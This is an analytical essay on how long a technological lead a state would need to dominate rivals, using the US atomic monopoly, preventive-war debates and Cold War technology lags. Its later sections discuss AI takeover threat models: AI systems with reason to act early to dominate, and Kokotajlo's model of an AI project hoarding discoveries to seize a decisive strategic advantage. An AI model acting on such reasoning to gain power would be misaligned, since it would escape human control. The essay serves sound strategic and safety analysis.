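# How long a technological lead a state would need to dominate its rivals

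## The question and the estimate drawn from the atomic bomb

How long would a state need to be the only one with a new weapon before it could dominate all its rivals? The atomic bomb is a natural place to start because the dates of the American monopoly are known exactly. The United States set off the first atomic explosion in a desert test on 16 July 1945 (described in *The Trinity Test*, a US government history from OSTI) and dropped two bombs on Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. American planes picked up the radioactivity, and President Harry Truman announced the explosion on 23 September in the statement *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R.* (1949). The United States had therefore been the only country with atomic bombs for four years, one month and thirteen days.

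The United States did not dominate the world during its atomic monopoly, and it never made an all-out attempt, so the question is what it could have done. No one in Washington knew how long the monopoly would last. The National Security Archive's *Newly Declassified Documents Trace Beginnings of Superpower Nuclear Arms Race* (2019) recounts how hard it was for American intelligence to follow the Soviet project.

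In 2018 Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems under human control, published a short online post called *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*. He guessed that a four-year technological lead was enough for a state to dominate its rivals and that a two-year lead probably was not, and he asked people who knew the history to correct him. Several words in his guess need precise definitions before anyone can do that.

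### The terms

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition of it as "a level of technological and other advantages" that would let its holder achieve complete world domination. A state that could disarm every other state at the press of a button would have such an advantage.

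A government with such an advantage may not use it, either because the killing would be intolerable or because it never realises what it could do. The advantage also depends on the opposition at the time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. A state with a few bombs can destroy a few cities and still be far from ruling anyone. The same entry adds that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction, since the dominant party might have to be safe from existing and future attacks.

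A lead is how far the front-runner is ahead of the next competitor, measured in calendar years unless otherwise stated. The American lead in atomic bombs was a little over four years, counted from the first American test to the first Soviet test. The minimum lead is the shortest lead that would give a decisive strategic advantage under stated assumptions. If three years would be enough and two and a half would not, the minimum lead is between the two.

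Cost-effectiveness is the military effect a state obtains per unit of money, so a figure for it means little unless the effect is specified. Analysts often use explosive energy, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. They could also count deaths or targets destroyed, which can give quite different results. For example, a very large bomb may cost little per ton of TNT equivalent but a lot per target destroyed if most of its blast falls on rubble.

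"Cost" is also ambiguous. The marginal cost is the cost of one more weapon, while the average cost is all the spending so far, including development, divided by the number of weapons built. For the first atomic bombs, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, a study of how suddenly explosives improved, gives a marginal cost of about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent and an average cost of $111,000, in 2014 dollars.

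New weapons usually get cheaper or better after the first one works. A technology's cost-effectiveness curve shows how its cost-effectiveness changes in the years after its first working example. For example, a new weapon might give half as much effect per dollar as the old one in its first year, the same in its third and ten times as much in its eighth. The crossover point is when the new weapon becomes more cost-effective than the one it replaces, which in this example is just after the third year.

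Production time is the time from the first working example to a force large enough to matter and able to reach its targets. A state that flies a prototype bomber in 1940 and can send two hundred such bombers over enemy factories in 1943 has a production time of three years.

A quantity's doubling time is the number of years it takes to double. For steady growth at a yearly rate *g*, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), so an economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about twenty years.

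### Christiano's estimate

Split into separate claims, Christiano's estimate comes to five premises:

1. It took about four years to make atomic bombs.
2. It took about another four years for them to overtake conventional explosives substantially.
3. The wider economy had a doubling time of about twenty years.
4. A four-year lead in atomic bombs amounted to a decisive strategic advantage.
5. A two-year lead probably did not.

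The choice of cost as the measure in premise 2 matters because the bomb brought a sudden leap in explosive power, while gains in cost-effectiveness took longer to arrive. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best one was 4,500 times more potent. An AI Impacts study put the jump in energy per kilogram at around seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The same study found no clear progress in energy per dollar, though the evidence was weak.

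Christiano judged that atomic and conventional explosives cost about the same per ton of TNT equivalent during the Second World War and probably for several years after it. He reckoned that atomic bombing could compete with firebombing on cost per death, even if the whole cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, is spread over the bombs produced during the war. By 1950, when the stockpile held more than a hundred bombs, he estimated that atomic bombing was an order of magnitude cheaper per death. He also thought atomic bombs were much easier to deliver.

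The crossover date therefore depends on which effect is measured. The two kinds of bombing were already close in deaths per dollar in 1945, but the atomic bomb still had no advantage in energy per dollar some years later. "Substantially overtake" presumably refers to the tenfold gap in 1950, well after any crossover in deaths per dollar. The post gives no starting date for the four years in premise 1, so anyone checking that number has to choose one.

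Premise 3 provides a growth rate for judging how sudden the change was by the standards of its time, since a change that took eight years would be slow in an economy that doubled every two. An economy that doubles every twenty years grows by about 15% in four years and about 32% in eight. If premises 1 and 2 are right, the bomb went from a project to a much cheaper way of destroying cities while the economy grew by roughly a third.

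No calculation supports premises 4 and 5. Christiano wrote that a four-year lead "seems like" it would be decisive, and that this is much shorter than the lead any other technology would require. His best guess was that a two-year lead would fall short. Together, the two premises put the minimum lead between two and four years.

The first two premises suggest a reason for the guess, although the post never states it. The leader gets its first bomb in year four of its programme, and by year eight its bombs are clearly better value than conventional ones. A rival four years behind tests its first bomb in year eight, so the leader reaches that point while no rival can respond with nuclear weapons. A rival two years behind tests in year six, when the leader still gets only a modest advantage from each dollar it spends on bombs. On this reading, the cost-effectiveness curve sets the minimum lead.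 It also puts the leader's best chance near the end of its monopoly, around 1949 in the American case, and a leader that does not know when the monopoly will end could easily miss it.

Christiano listed the errors he thought most likely: a smaller lead might already be decisive, cost-effectiveness might have improved faster after the war than he imagined, or the numbers might be wrong altogether for some reason he had not seen. The first two would tend to shorten the minimum lead, so his specific worry, as far as he had one, was that he had made the bomb look too gradual. He did not want to investigate in detail because the subject was tangential to his interests. He wanted the example to be "roughly accurate or tagged as inaccurate", and he asked what in it was most wrong or suspect.

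Many of the readers who responded disagreed with the estimate. One thought that the United States probably did have a decisive advantage and chose not to use it. Another thought that such an advantage would have taken ten years to build, since in 1949 there were too few bombs to stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. Others doubted that slow propeller bombers could have got past jet fighters. One reader proposed measuring time per target destroyed instead of dollars per ton of TNT, because a single successful mission could now do as much damage as a whole bombing campaign.

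### Why he asked

Christiano was considering how abruptly AI might change the balance of power. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work, would probably arrive gradually. He reasoned that somebody would build a slightly worse version first, and that this version would already transform the world. The atomic bomb fit this view poorly, and he said it was slightly influencing his views about AI.

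He thought there were unusually good reasons for the bomb to be an exception. Physics allows only a few kinds of stored energy, he wrote, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy. An engineer also can't save money on a chain reaction by settling for a weaker or less reliable one, so a state could not build a cheap, crude atomic bomb first. He cautioned that the numbers might not carry over to AI, because atomic bombs needed large-scale manufacturing and information technology can change much faster than manufacturing on that scale can.

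The link between speed and dominance predates the post. In 2014, in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group that Katja Grace ran on Bostrom's chapter, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a project whose abilities grew fast enough could come to dominate, especially if most of the world did not expect it. Without such rapid growth, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The length of the lead has since become a practical matter for people who want the United States to race China to advanced AI. Mateusz notes that they seldom use Bostrom's term. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, of a "decisive economic and military advantage". IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a small initial lead growing quickly once one side automates AI research, until it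 is large enough to yield a military advantage. None of these descriptions includes a number of years.

### What would test each premise

Records of spending, output and growth can largely settle premises 1 to 3. Premises 4 and 5 are harder to settle because they concern a war, or a threat of war, that never took place. They depend on what domination requires, what the United States could have built and delivered before August 1949, and whether other states would have let it finish.

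| Part | What it tests |
|---|---|
| When an advantage counts as decisive | Premises 4 and 5: what the leader must be able to do to its rivals |
| Measuring a lead in years, in ideas and in capability | Premises 4 and 5: whether calendar years are the right unit |
| What atomic bombs cost, and how the cost curve sets the minimum lead | Premise 2, and the reasoning from it to premises 4 and 5 |
| Production time: from the first bomb to a usable arsenal | Premise 4: how large a usable force the United States had before the monopoly ended |
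| How rivals close the gap | Premise 4: whether a leader can count on keeping its four years |
| Past wars between technologically unequal sides | Premise 4, and the remark that other technologies need longer leads |
| Comparing a weapons programme with the growth of the economy | Premises 1 and 3 |
| How long a lead in AI would have to be | Whether the estimate carries over to AI |
| What the evidence supports | All five premises together |

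## When an advantage counts as decisive

Checking Christiano's last two premises, that a four-year lead was decisive and a two-year lead probably was not, means deciding what the leader must be able to do to its rivals. Bostrom's definition requires complete world domination, but many people who argue about the atomic monopoly mean something weaker. In the discussion under his post, Christiano wrote that the United States probably had a decisive advantage because, for example, it could have kept the Soviet Union from building a bomb. One reader thought it was enough that no government could have opposed American will, even if the United States did not control every city.

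Christiano and his readers conflated three standards for a decisive advantage: ruling the whole world, forcing the main rival to surrender, and stopping every rival from acquiring the same weapon. Each requires a lead of a different length.

### What each standard requires

To stop rivals from acquiring the weapon, the leader has to act before any of them tests one. It might bomb a rival's laboratories and factories, if it knows where they are, or threaten the rival's cities until it admits inspectors. If this works, even a short lead could become permanent. However, the leader has to do the same to every state that tries later. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, so the United States would have had to impose inspections on two of its allies.

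Forcing the main rival to surrender may require a longer lead, because the leader needs time both to build a large enough arsenal and to fight the war. If the arsenal takes three years and the war takes two, a leader with a four-year lead would face a nuclear-armed enemy in the last year of the war, unless its attacks had delayed the enemy's programme. American planners in the late 1940s expected a long war. The political scientist Paul Avey describes their plans in *Tempting Fate* (2019), a study of why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them. American and British troops would leave most of the European mainland, and bombers would slowly wear down Soviet industry while the United States raised an army large enough to retake Europe or threaten Russia itself. The leader could avoid such a war if its rival gave in to a threat, so the lead it needs depends heavily on whether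 threats work.

Ruling the world is the most demanding goal because the leader needs lasting obedience from allies and neutral states as well as from the defeated rival. It would soon lose its position if other states could build their own bombs, so world rule more or less requires a permanent monopoly on the weapon. But either a permanent monopoly or a Soviet surrender could have happened without the other. The Soviet Union could have given up its bomb programme and kept its army in Eastern Europe, and a Soviet surrender would not have stopped Britain from building a bomb.

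World rule therefore requires the longest minimum lead. The order of the other two goals, forcing a surrender and keeping the monopoly, depends on the rival. If its government would rather fight than admit inspectors, the leader has to defeat it first, so keeping the monopoly takes at least as long as forcing a surrender.

### Positions short of domination

Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, uses the term "major strategic advantage" for something less than a decisive strategic advantage. He defines it as an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means ten million or more deaths. He introduced the term because an AI system could do that much harm before it was able to take over the world.

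The atomic monopoly shows that a major strategic advantage can fall well short of a decisive one. If each bomb killed 100,000 people, roughly the toll at Hiroshima, a hundred bombs would kill ten million. Avey puts the American stockpile at 50 bombs in 1948 and 170 in 1949, so the United States may have had a major strategic advantage by the end of its monopoly, provided its bombers could reach their targets. But the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the war against Germany without surrendering.

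A "point of no return" is a date rather than a level of power. Daniel Kokotajlo uses the phrase in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* for the moment when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to make much difference. That could happen years before any AI system holds political power. For example, political factions with powerful persuasion tools might by then have made it hopeless to get governments to take the risk seriously.

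A rival may lose its last chance to catch up well before it surrenders. The leader also loses its last chance to prevent the rival's bomb some time before the rival's first test, because an attack takes time to prepare and carry out. If that took a year, the United States would have had to start by August 1948 to stop the Soviet bomb, which was first tested in August 1949. It could therefore have used only about three years of its four-year lead to decide whether to attack.

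### The case for preventive war

The mathematician John von Neumann was a prominent supporter of preventive war against the Soviet Union, an attack meant to stop a rival from growing stronger. In 1948 he became a consultant to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked on nuclear strategy for the US Air Force. His best-known remark on the subject is "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He was confident that Soviet spies had obtained many details of the bomb's design, so he expected the Soviet Union to build its own. He thought that once it had an arsenal, there would be a war far more destructive than one fought at once.

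This argument depends on how likely the later war was. Suppose an early attack would kill *x* people and a later war would kill *y* people with probability *q*. Attacking early then saves lives only if *x* is less than *qy*. If the early attack would kill ten million people and the later war two hundred million, the later war must be more than 5% likely. Von Neumann thought it was close to certain, and it never came. That counts against his estimate but doesn't show that the probability was below 5%, because a war with a one-in-three chance of happening would also usually not happen. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the early attack fails and starts a long war in Europe.

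Sotala describes a similar pressure among AI systems. If two systems could each come to dominate given enough time, each has a reason to act early, even with a slim chance of success, when waiting would lower that chance.

President Truman had a similar thought at least once. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) quotes a note he wrote in June 1946, telling himself to "get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand", drop one on Stalin, make the United Nations work and "eventually set up a free world". He did not say how he would get the Soviet Union to accept this. The note reads more like an outburst than a plan, and the United States had only nine bombs that year.

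*Superintelligent takeover*, an article in the magazine Dialogue Review, describes two options that it says people seriously discussed at the time. The United States could have built up its arsenal and threatened the Soviet Union, then destroyed the Soviet capacity to develop nuclear weapons if the threat failed. Or it could have used its nuclear monopoly to bring about a world government with itself at the centre. The article gives both options a fair chance of success. However, the strike only had to end one country's bomb programme, while the world government needed everyone's obedience, so even a good reason to think the strike would have worked is little reason to think the world government would have.

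### Why no attack came

Bas and Coe argue that American officials hesitated to go to war partly because they expected the US nuclear monopoly to last much longer than it did. They note that other scholars have emphasised that the country was unprepared for a war or that its leaders had moral qualms about one.

This comes from a mathematical model in which two states bargain over a stream of benefits while a new weapon spreads. In each round, one state proposes a division of the benefits, and the other accepts it, rejects it peacefully or goes to war. The winner of a war takes all the benefits from then on, and both sides continue to suffer from the damage. After each peaceful round, a state that lacks the weapon has some chance of getting it. War is more likely when the states expect a large, probable and lasting shift in power, because the state about to grow stronger cannot credibly promise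 not to exploit its new strength.

A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows why the expected length of the monopoly matters. Say the leader looks twenty years ahead. It would win a war with probability 0.9 while it has a monopoly, and with probability 0.5 afterwards. In peacetime its yearly share of the benefits equals its chance of winning. War damage would cost it 0.25 a year. Then:

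- attacking now is worth 20 × (0.9 − 0.25) = 13;
- waiting is worth 0.9*m* + 0.5(20 − *m*), where *m* is the number of years the monopoly lasts.

Waiting is worth 11.6 if the monopoly lasts four years and 16 if it lasts fifteen. The leader does better by attacking if the monopoly is shorter than seven and a half years, and by waiting if it is longer. On these numbers, a government that knew it had four years would attack, but if it believed it had fifteen, it would let those four years pass. So a long lead may make domination easier while expecting one makes an attempt less likely.

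Bas and Coe claim only "some evidence" for this explanation in the American case. It is compatible with the others, since an official who was confident about the monopoly could also have hated the idea of starting a war.

Truman's conduct suggests that he did hate it. According to Avey, he kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime and hoped for a while that international control would emerge. In September 1948 he approved NSC 30, a policy paper that told the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons if war came. His defence secretary, James Forrestal, recalled Truman saying he prayed he would never have to decide to use them, but that nobody should doubt he would if necessary. Truman was apparently willing to use the bomb if war broke out, but not to start one.

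### What the monopoly achieved as a threat

Strategists distinguish deterrence, discouraging a rival from doing something, from compellence, making it do something or stop what it is already doing. Using threats to make the Soviet Union surrender or close its bomb programme would have been compellence. Some scholars have expected a nuclear monopoly to make compellence very effective. Avey quotes Robert Pape, who wrote that when nuclear capabilities are completely one-sided and the coercer's capability is relatively unlimited, success is "virtually assured".

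The American atomic monopoly did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin, its most direct challenge to the United States in those years. In June 1948 the Western powers agreed to create a West German state and announced a new currency for their occupation zones. The Soviet Union stopped road traffic to the western part of Berlin on 19 June and cut off the railways and waterways five days later. It hoped either to reopen the question of Germany's future or to push the Western powers out of the city. On 15 July the United States announced that it would send sixty B-29s to Britain, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima. Those planes could not carry atomic bombs. The Soviets probably knew this, and they did not react. Western planes kept the city supplied, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having prevented the creation of the West German state.

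The Soviets were careful throughout, though. They could have jammed the radar that guided the airlift, but they kept helping Western officials manage the air routes. They also let food and coal reach West Berlin from their own zone, and they did not prepare for an immediate military campaign. Avey thinks fear of the bomb contributed to this restraint, since Soviet leaders expected the United States to use atomic weapons in any war. He concedes that there is little direct evidence that they considered an American atomic response when making decisions about Berlin. Stalin also had other good reasons to avoid a war so soon after the last one.

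The American nuclear monopoly may have limited how far the Soviet Union would go, but it also gave Stalin an urgent reason to end that monopoly. "Build the bomb—it will remove the great danger from us," he told his scientists. After the first Soviet test, he remarked that if it had come a year or eighteen months later, the Americans might have tested a bomb on the Soviet Union. The historian David Holloway, whom Avey follows here, concludes that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more cautious about using force but less willing to compromise, because it did not want to look weak.

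This evidence concerns only the effect of having a monopoly. The United States never threatened the Soviet Union with atomic attack if it refused to surrender or stop its bomb programme, so nobody knows how Stalin would have answered.

### The record since 1945

Avey counts sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010 and nineteen between non-nuclear states, and observes that the two kinds are about equally common. The totals alone are weak evidence about deterrence, because they do not account for how many pairs of states of each kind had something to fight over.

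When states without nuclear weapons fought nuclear states, the nuclear side was usually much stronger in conventional forces too. Avey found that the typical gap in income per person between the two sides was three to five times larger than in wars between non-nuclear states. The non-nuclear side did not threaten its opponent's survival or nuclear arsenal in any of the sixteen wars. Avey argues that a nuclear strike can harm allies, turn other countries against the attacker or encourage them to build bombs, and that it achieves little if the enemy isn't very dangerous. A weak state can therefore fight a nuclear power and gamble that its opponent won't consider a nuclear strike worthwhile, while a strong state, such as the Soviet Union in 1948, has to be more careful.

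He also studied four disputes in detail: the Soviet Union against the United States from 1945 to 1949, China against the United States from 1949 to 1964, Egypt against Israel from 1967 to 1979, and Iraq against the United States from 1979 to 2003. In three of them, opponents took the nuclear state's weapons seriously even though it had few. In all four, the weaker side could have avoided a major conflict. Avey deliberately left out cases in which nothing happened. That suits his question about how states behave in a dispute, but it excludes some successes of nuclear threats, such as when a government quietly drops its plans.

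He concludes that a nuclear state cannot simply dominate its non-nuclear opponents. Other researchers consider nuclear weapons more effective. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, for instance, found that nuclear states tend to prevail in crises with non-nuclear ones. But they count any concession as a success, and a state can win many concessions without coming close to forcing a surrender.

China entered the Korean War despite a very large nuclear disadvantage. By October 1950 the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, ending the American monopoly, but the United States had about 300 bombs and China had none. Chinese troops still crossed into North Korea on the night of 19 October. Mao Zedong feared having American troops permanently on his border more than he feared fighting them, and his government had sought Soviet air support beforehand. More than 420,000 Chinese soldiers and about 54,000 Americans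 died in the war, according to the figures Avey uses, but the United States did not use the bomb. China could not have carried the war beyond the Korean peninsula, which fits Avey's account. The Soviet alliance with China also gave the United States a reason for restraint that it would not have had two years earlier.

Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue that having more or better nuclear weapons than a rival gives a state no useful power to coerce it. Their report for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, examines four crises: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, and the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan. In their reading, the leaders involved found superiority irrelevant at best and a source of dangerous pressure at worst. They say that Matthew Kroenig and others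 who draw the opposite lesson omit inconvenient facts, including concessions by the supposedly superior side.

These crises involved rival nuclear powers, so they are poor evidence about what a monopoly can do. They are more relevant to how quickly an advantage fades. If Preble and Ruiz are right, a lead loses most of its coercive value once the rival has a force that could survive an attack and retaliate, however many more weapons the leader has.

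### Unable or unwilling

*Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's online summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, argues that the United States had a decisive strategic advantage at the end of the war but chose not to use it to dominate the world, because the moral, economic, political and human costs of conquest were too high. The summary also quotes Bostrom's general reasons why a dominant power might hold back, including "confusion and uncertainty" and "coordination problems". For example, people plotting to seize power have to worry that a smaller group among them will overthrow the rest.

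"The costs were too high" can describe a limit on willingness or a limit on capability, however. One way to separate them is to ask whether a government that didn't care how many people it killed would also have held back. Revulsion at burning cities would not have stopped such a government, so it is a limit on willingness. But the Soviet army might well have deterred it. NSC 20/4, a policy paper Truman approved in November 1948, estimated that Soviet forces could overrun all of continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. The risk of losing Western Europe made an attack unattractive even to a government with no scruples, so it is a limit on capability.

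Risk makes it harder to say when an advantage is decisive. If an attack had a 50% chance of bringing world control and a 50% chance of ruin, a reckless government might launch it and a cautious one would refuse. Anyone who calls an advantage decisive should therefore say how likely success has to be. Neither Christiano's post nor Bostrom's definition gives a probability.

Capability also depends on earlier choices. The American arsenal was small in 1948 partly because the government was not preparing to attack anyone. One of Christiano's readers therefore argued that the actual stockpile understates what the United States could have had if it had kept up wartime production. This is a fair point about the minimum lead, which assumes a state makes the best use of its time. But the question then becomes how much the state could have produced, and rearming for an attack would also have given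 its rival more warning.

An ultimatum, unlike a bomb, works only if the enemy believes that refusing it would bring an attack, so willingness to attack is part of the capability to threaten. The states in Avey's cases looked for actions that they thought their opponents would not consider worth a nuclear response. A government known for its reluctance to kill civilians might therefore be able to win a war but unable to get a surrender without fighting.

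The fact that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union is weak evidence about what it could have done. The war plans are better evidence, and they count against a quick Soviet surrender in 1948 and therefore against American world rule. It is less clear whether an ultimatum could have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb, because nobody issued one.

Another of Christiano's readers objected that the United States did not know it had only four years. Officials misjudged when the Soviet bomb would come, and Avey notes that few people in the government or the military knew how many bombs the United States had. This is no objection under Bostrom's definition, because a poorly informed government still has the capability. But it means that a minimum lead worked out for a perfectly informed government is too short for a real one. Suppose preparing for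 a war and winning it would take three years. A government that knows it has a four-year lead can start at once and finish with a year to spare. A government that expects a fifteen-year lead might wait five years before starting, and it would then need an eight-year lead.

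## Measuring a lead in years, in ideas and in capability

The United States had the atomic bomb about four years before the Soviet Union. One could also measure its lead by what American scientists knew and Soviet scientists didn't, or by comparing the damage each side could do to the other. These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a rival may fall further behind in knowledge even as it gets closer in years.

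### Three measures and how to convert them

A lead in years is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current position. A lead in discoveries is the number of useful discoveries the leader has and the follower lacks. A lead in capability is the ratio of what the leader can do to what the follower can do, and it has to refer to a particular effect, such as targets destroyed per month.

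Suppose the leader has *D* discoveries that the follower lacks, and the follower gains *r* discoveries a year. The lead in years is then *D*/*r*. If each discovery raises capability by the same fraction *s*, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is (1 + *s*) to the power *D*. For example, if the leader has 30 extra discoveries, the follower gains 10 a year and each discovery adds 5%, the leader is three years ahead and has about 4.3 times the follower's capability.

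Real technologies often don't follow these rules. Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, an essay about AI, that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to make a bomb. Stolen knowledge reduced the American lead in discoveries, but the Soviet Union still had to produce the bomb material. Discoveries also differ in value, so a follower might match the leader's number of discoveries and still lack the one that matters. According to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, China kept the secret of making silk for over two thousand years.

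A long lead in years does not always bring power. Bostrom notes that in the early 1970s British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Academics discovered these ideas in 1976 and 1978. Britain was years ahead of the published research, but this lead brought it nowhere near dominating anyone.

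Capability ratios can mislead when the follower has none of the new weapon. In 1948 the ratio of American to Soviet atomic bombs was infinite, yet American planners expected to lose most of the European mainland if war broke out. A useful ratio must compare something both sides could do, such as destroying each other's armies.

Kokotajlo suggests comparing states by Elo ratings, the points system that ranks chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has about a 90% chance of winning. He guesses that in 1941 the Axis powers were about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would have given them about a 15% chance. Such ratings would supply the probability of success that Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage leaves out. However, a chess rating is based on many games, and the Second World War happened only once, so his guess can't be tested in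 the same way.

Capability also depends on size. In Katja Grace's reading group, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought even that would give it only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant replied that the team could target a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, instead of outproducing everyone. A large state needs a much smaller technological advantage for either goal. If it already has a quarter of the world's output, it can outproduce everyone else by becoming a little more than three times as productive. Any minimum lead in years therefore applies only to a leader of a particular size.

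Converting a ratio into years requires a growth rate. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the American company Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing power in 2025 than the Chinese AI companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. If the two Chinese companies doubled their spending every year, they would need 3.3 years to reach Anthropic's 2025 level, or 2.1 years if they tripled it every year. Reaching that level of spending would not guarantee that their AI matched Anthropic's.

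### How long leads have lasted

Bostrom estimated the lag between the first and second country in six technology races of the Cold War:

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission (atomic) bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
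| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

He concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. But three of the six lags were four months or less, and the other three were at least three years. Only the atomic bomb and the multiple-warhead missile gave a country the four-year lead that Christiano thought would be enough. The longest lead, five years in multiple-warhead missiles, did not let the United States dominate a rival that already had plenty of nuclear missiles.

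Bostrom calls these figures very approximate, because the lag depends on which achievements count as equivalent. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, nine months after the first American fusion test. The 36-month figure counts to 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got most of its energy from fusion. The choice of milestone also changes who was ahead in missiles. The United States was first to put an intercontinental missile into service, but the Soviet Union had flown one in August 1957, more than a year before an American missile flew that far.

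Lags were much longer in earlier centuries. Chinese potters were making porcelain by about the year 600, and Europeans mastered it only in the eighteenth century. Bostrom thinks that knowledge now spreads faster and that surveillance and globalisation may shorten lags further.

### Kokotajlo's model of hoarded discoveries

Kokotajlo built a simple model to show that one AI project could take over the world without making discoveries faster than the rest of the world combined. Many people who expect AI to develop gradually argue that a project would have to be that fast, so they doubt that any could take over.

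In Kokotajlo's model, several projects make discoveries, each at its own rate, and can publish or hoard them. Each project can use its own hoard and everything that has been published, so only the hoards create differences in the discoveries available to them. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most discoveries to use, even if the others together discover far more. If it also adds to its hoard fastest, its lead in discoveries keeps growing. Kokotajlo noted that the lead would grow even faster if having more discoveries sped up a project's research.

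He then estimated how long a lead such a project would need. He believed that a thirty-year lead would have been enough during and after the Industrial Revolution, and he assumed that AI would make progress ten to a hundred times faster, which gave a minimum lead of 0.3 to 3 years. Leads of that length are fairly common, so he put the chance that some project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, even if AI developed gradually.

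For example, he imagined a project that starts a year ahead and loses half its lead to leaks, spying and sales of its technology. He equated the remaining six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But if progress were 10 to 100 times faster, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, which might well fall short of the 30 years he thought would be enough.

### The mistake he found

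In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage"), Kokotajlo withdrew the argument. He had shown that a lead in discoveries could grow, but had only assumed that the lead in years would last too. As far as he could tell, none of the original essay's critics had noticed this mistake.

He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches the motorway three seconds after the first. The same thing happens if every project keeps all its discoveries to itself and makes new ones in proportion to those it already has. Suppose the leader has 200 discoveries, the follower has 100, and both totals double every year. A year later they have 400 and 200. The leader is now ahead by 200 discoveries instead of 100, but its lead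 is still one year.

In reality, projects publish a lot. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research. This is like a wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90% of the front car's acceleration. The front car still gets slightly further ahead in distance, but the time between the cars shrinks a lot.

A lead of 30 hoarded discoveries equals a three-year lead when the field makes 10 discoveries a year, because a follower that can use all of the field's discoveries needs three years to gain another 30. When the field makes 100 a year, the same 30 discoveries equal a lead of about four months, and the leader would need to hoard 300 to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead while AI sped up progress would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during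 the twentieth century.

How badly this hurts the leader depends on how much of its progress it makes itself. Suppose it begins with 30 hoarded discoveries while everyone else publishes 10 a year, and the published total then doubles every year. The follower hoards nothing. With these invented numbers, the lead changes as follows:

| Share of its new discoveries that the leader makes and hoards | Lead once the field is 10 times faster | Lead once the field is 100 times faster |
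|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 discoveries, or 5 months | 189 discoveries, or 2 months |
| 30% | 86 discoveries, or 10 months | 642 discoveries, or 8 months |
| Two thirds | 290 discoveries, or 35 months | 2,887 discoveries, or 35 months |

The leader's hoard grows in every case, but the leader has to make about two thirds of its discoveries itself to stay nearly three years ahead. If the field accelerated more gradually, the leader would have more time to add to its hoard and lose less of its lead.

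Kokotajlo still thought a single company could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did a large enough share of the research. He guessed that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a speed-up lasting several years would probably be enough. He also said that attracting talent and investment, or lobbying for rules that hold back competitors, might help a leader stay ahead, but that such effects would have to be very strong to overcome the general speed-up.

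### Whether years are the right measure

One reader of the review asked whether the ability to dominate would depend on the lead in discoveries instead of the lead in years. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky", since it measured leads in years but also assumed that fewer years would be needed as progress sped up. He thought there was probably a better model based on discoveries. He said that good evidence for one would be if the lead in years needed for domination had shrunk in proportion to the rise in discoveries per year, but he had no data on this.

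If the reader is right, the minimum lead is a fixed number of discoveries. Suppose it is 300. That is a lead of thirty years when the field makes 10 discoveries a year, three years when it makes 100, and less than four months when it makes 1,000. Kokotajlo had assumed the same proportional shrinkage, so counting discoveries does not fix his original argument. A project that has hoarded 30 discoveries still has to find and hoard another 270, however fast the field moves.

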